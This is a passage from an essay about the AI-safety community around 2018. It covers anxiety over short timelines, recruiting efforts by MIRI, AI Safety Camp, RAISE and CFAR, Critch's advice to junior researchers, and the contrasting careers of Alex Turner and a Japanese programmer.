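People in the same circles continued to have this trouble, whether or not they had read Arnold. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person described seeking counselling after their timelines shortened by about 20 years in a few months. They compared it to a terminal diagnosis, with added uncertainty and some isolation. Antidepressants helped. The person moved their career towards AI and gave all their donations to reducing existential risk, but also kept saving for retirement, spent more on enjoying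 life and threw more parties. This is close to what Arnold meant by a marathon, although the person needed medical help to manage it.

Worry can also turn into resentment. *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts* suggests that people should ask themselves whether they feel betrayed by a world that ignored their concerns about AI, and whether a "screw them" feeling drives some of what they say about the subject.

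### Recruiting for a small field

In a later comment, Arnold wrote that the AI risk community had grown in ten years from a few online discussion groups to a collection of organisations with millions of dollars. He thought people were now scarcer than money. Henry Kissinger had endorsed the concern about AI risk that same week.

Several groups used the post's comment section to recruit. Matthew Graves wrote that MIRI was hiring engineers, who didn't need to know much about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want). The organiser of a contest for alignment ideas invited entries of any size, from people at any skill level, and promised everyone feedback.

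An organiser of the AI Safety Camp was taking applications for the first camp, on 12–22 April. Participants would propose their own projects in machine-learning safety, policy, human values or the theory of rational agents, and experts from existing organisations would help refine them. The aim was to draft publishable papers while using as little of the experts' time as possible. Arnold or another reader asked who was running the camp. The organiser replied that the team were mostly young Europeans who hadn't published much on AI safety and might therefore misjudge what researchers needed.

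The same person was involved in RAISE, an online AI safety course. Its volunteers had finished the scripts for a first unit, on corrigibility (whether an AI will let people correct it or switch it off). Robert Miles, who ran a YouTube channel on AI safety, was starting to film it. The organiser admitted that they had taken too long to publish anything and test it on students.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley charity that Critch had co-founded, taught workshops on clear thinking. It had traditionally stayed neutral about which causes its students should support, but by December 2016 it had changed its mission to focus partly on AI safety, as Zolayvar (2016) noted in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*. Anna Salamon of CFAR disliked that description and suggested "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential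 risk", though she conceded that she hadn't yet found a clear way to say it.

By the end of 2019, CFAR staff were spending about half of their workshop days educating potential alignment researchers, in programmes CFAR ran with MIRI. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), the staff invited questions, including why they did so much of this recruiting and why they "wouldn't be happy doing only that". One of them thought CFAR should also help people stay sane and reasonable while they take dramatic AI scenarios seriously.

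Readers of Arnold's post also argued about what should attract people to AI safety. One asked whether anyone had tried hiring skilled people who didn't share the community's values. Another had started working on alignment just to get attention on LessWrong, and thought the field should offer ordinary rewards such as money, citations and feedback. The worry was that large rewards attract people who don't know how to contribute, and who find it easier to redefine AI safety as something already prestigious, such as fixing self-driving cars, than to solve the hard problem.

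Defenders of ordinary rewards answered that people cooperate for pay all the time. They added that AI research in general had become very prestigious during the decade, which seemed to have sped up progress despite the hype. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people who build AI systems find out fairly quickly whether they work, while nobody in 2018 had an AGI on which to test an alignment idea.

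### Critch's advice to junior researchers

Critch had a similar worry about people who sincerely cared. Someone in an email thread with him shared his views, with his permission, in a post that was on LessWrong by 21 May 2018, *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*. He objected to the advice that people worried about AI should go and build it so they would be there to help make it safe. He feared this would fill companies with people who were "concerned about safety" but did nothing relevant, and that their presence would reassure everyone else. Some might even start competing laboratories to be near the technology, which would make the race worse.

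He compared them to environmentalists who study the roots of an obscure tree and tell themselves they are working on climate change. He had more respect for climate scientists who had estimated their own chance of soon discovering bacteria that could safely remove excess carbon from the atmosphere. He thought society could happily pay for research on tree roots, as long as nobody pretended it was preventing climate change.

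This is consistent with what he told Arnold, since in both cases people should understand the problem before they try to solve it. But the junior researchers were supposed to learn in graduate school, which usually comes with an income. A commenter reported that a first-year PhD student in Switzerland earned $40,000 without teaching. A funded PhD largely removes the need for savings for someone who can get a place, but it takes years and doesn't suit people who want to manage projects or work on policy.

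Critch also wanted people to stop repeating "do AI yourself" as a slogan, because slogans create social pressure and people then rationalise what they are doing. He didn't want to discourage any particular worried person from going into AI research. The same caution applies to "quit your job", which Critch had said in conversation to one person who could argue with him for an hour or two. The LessWrong post passed it on to readers who didn't have that chance.

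One LessWrong commenter thought newcomers needn't be so careful. The commenter supposed that 20% of the people in a field make 80% of the important advances, and that the same split applies again within that group, between people who choose their problems strategically and people who don't. Then 4% of the field (0.2 × 0.2) make 64% of the advances (0.8 × 0.8). The commenter suggested growing the field as much as possible, which would bring in more strategic people and also the remaining 36% of advances. These figures are only an illustration, and they leave out Critch's worry that the other 96% could create a false sense of security, which could make a bigger field worse than a smaller one.

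His test is also hard to apply when people disagree about what is relevant. Another commenter cited AI that learns from fewer examples. Most people would call this an advance in capability, but it might also make it easier to teach a machine what people value.

### Two careers

Two people who were trying to enter the field in 2018 later wrote about how it went, and neither had started because of the post. Alex Turner, a second-year PhD student working on computational chemistry, had posted on LessWrong about educating people on existential risk five days before Arnold's piece appeared. Turner's June 2018 account of changing direction links to Arnold's piece.

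In January, Turner believed he would have to study for years before he was worthy of working on AI safety. Then he saw an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Critch worked. Applicants needed strong mathematics and a research proposal, and Turner hadn't read any results in the field. He read a 29-page paper on open problems, chose the problem that interested him most, and had an idea in about twenty minutes. He assumed it was wrong and tried hard to disprove it, but his experiments supported it.

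During a car ride, Salamon asked Turner why he was working on molecules. It took him a week to face the question. His adviser didn't agree that safety measures for more advanced AI mattered, and switching meant giving up a paid position with no promise of funding after the summer. Turner asked CFAR's staff, his university's confidential services and safety researchers for advice. He also imagined looking back a year later on the move as a terrible mistake, and tried to explain what had gone wrong. The Center accepted him, and he found a new adviser.

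Turner wrote in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* that by the end of his PhD, he had two papers selected as spotlights at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and was about to start a research job at the Center. He had also spent years worrying about upvotes and about leaving himself open to criticism. He studied subjects such as topology partly because he felt he owed a debt until he knew as much as the thinkers he admired. When a high-status person wrote something confusing, Turner assumed he was misreading it. This resembles what the commenter had described in Berkeley, even though Turner was based in Oregon and his career was going well, so distance and success don't reliably protect people from it.

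The other person was a programmer in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, who explained in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) why he was giving up after four years. He had started in April 2016. A year later he took part-time work to support himself, and wrote software in the hope that Critch's Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative would hire him. The researcher Paul Christiano funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Two funds then rejected him. He had a place at an AI Safety Camp in Toronto, where one team was going to work on his proposal, but he couldn't find the money to live on during the camp.

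He said that everyone had treated him well and that the only person he wished had acted differently was himself. His results weren't good enough to win more funding, he dawdled, and he lived far from other researchers and didn't want to move his family. He thought his biggest strategic mistake was trying to produce results and get hired from the start instead of spending 2016–2018 learning the basics of machine learning.

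That fits Critch's advice to learn first. But the programmer later added that doing projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area, and Turner did well by starting on a problem long before he felt ready. A clearer difference is that Turner had an adviser and a supervisor, while the programmer had few people nearby. More savings would have given him more time, but he would still have had to build those relationships. Two cases can't show how often either outcome happens, and people who write up their careers aren't a random sample.

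The programmer also wrote that he had spent four years doing "what I should do" and would now try doing what was fun. He stayed partly involved in AI safety, and that October he began coordinating applications for the fifth AI Safety Camp.

### What Critch and Arnold did next

Critch worked full-time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI until 2021. By spring 2022 he was running Encultured AI, a company he had co-founded that now does business as HealthcareAgents, and spending about a day a week on research at the Center. He also co-founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund and designed its method of distributing donations, in which each member of a team assesses the applicants. The method was an attempt to deal with a problem he had described to Arnold in 2018, which was how hard it is for a donor to judge individuals.

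In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Critch listed earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate) among the ways he had tried to reduce existential risk. He had worked as a stock trader in 2014–15, before he joined MIRI. He had therefore tried both approaches when he advised people to work on the problem instead of donating. He also wrote that his views didn't fit neatly with any social group, and that he regretted not objecting sooner to how people had treated Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher.

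Arnold's post was partly an experiment in having a less busy friend write up a busy person's ideas, even if the busy person then had no time to answer comments. Critch's advice to junior researchers reached LessWrong in much the same way within four months. A reader outside the San Francisco Bay Area wanted more posts like Arnold's, because they were probably missing ideas that circulated there.

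Arnold also built the first version of LessWrong's reactions, which let readers respond to a particular claim without writing a comment. In *Benito's Shortform Feed*, Benito thanked him for it and said he expected some of the reactions to fail and be replaced by newer ones.
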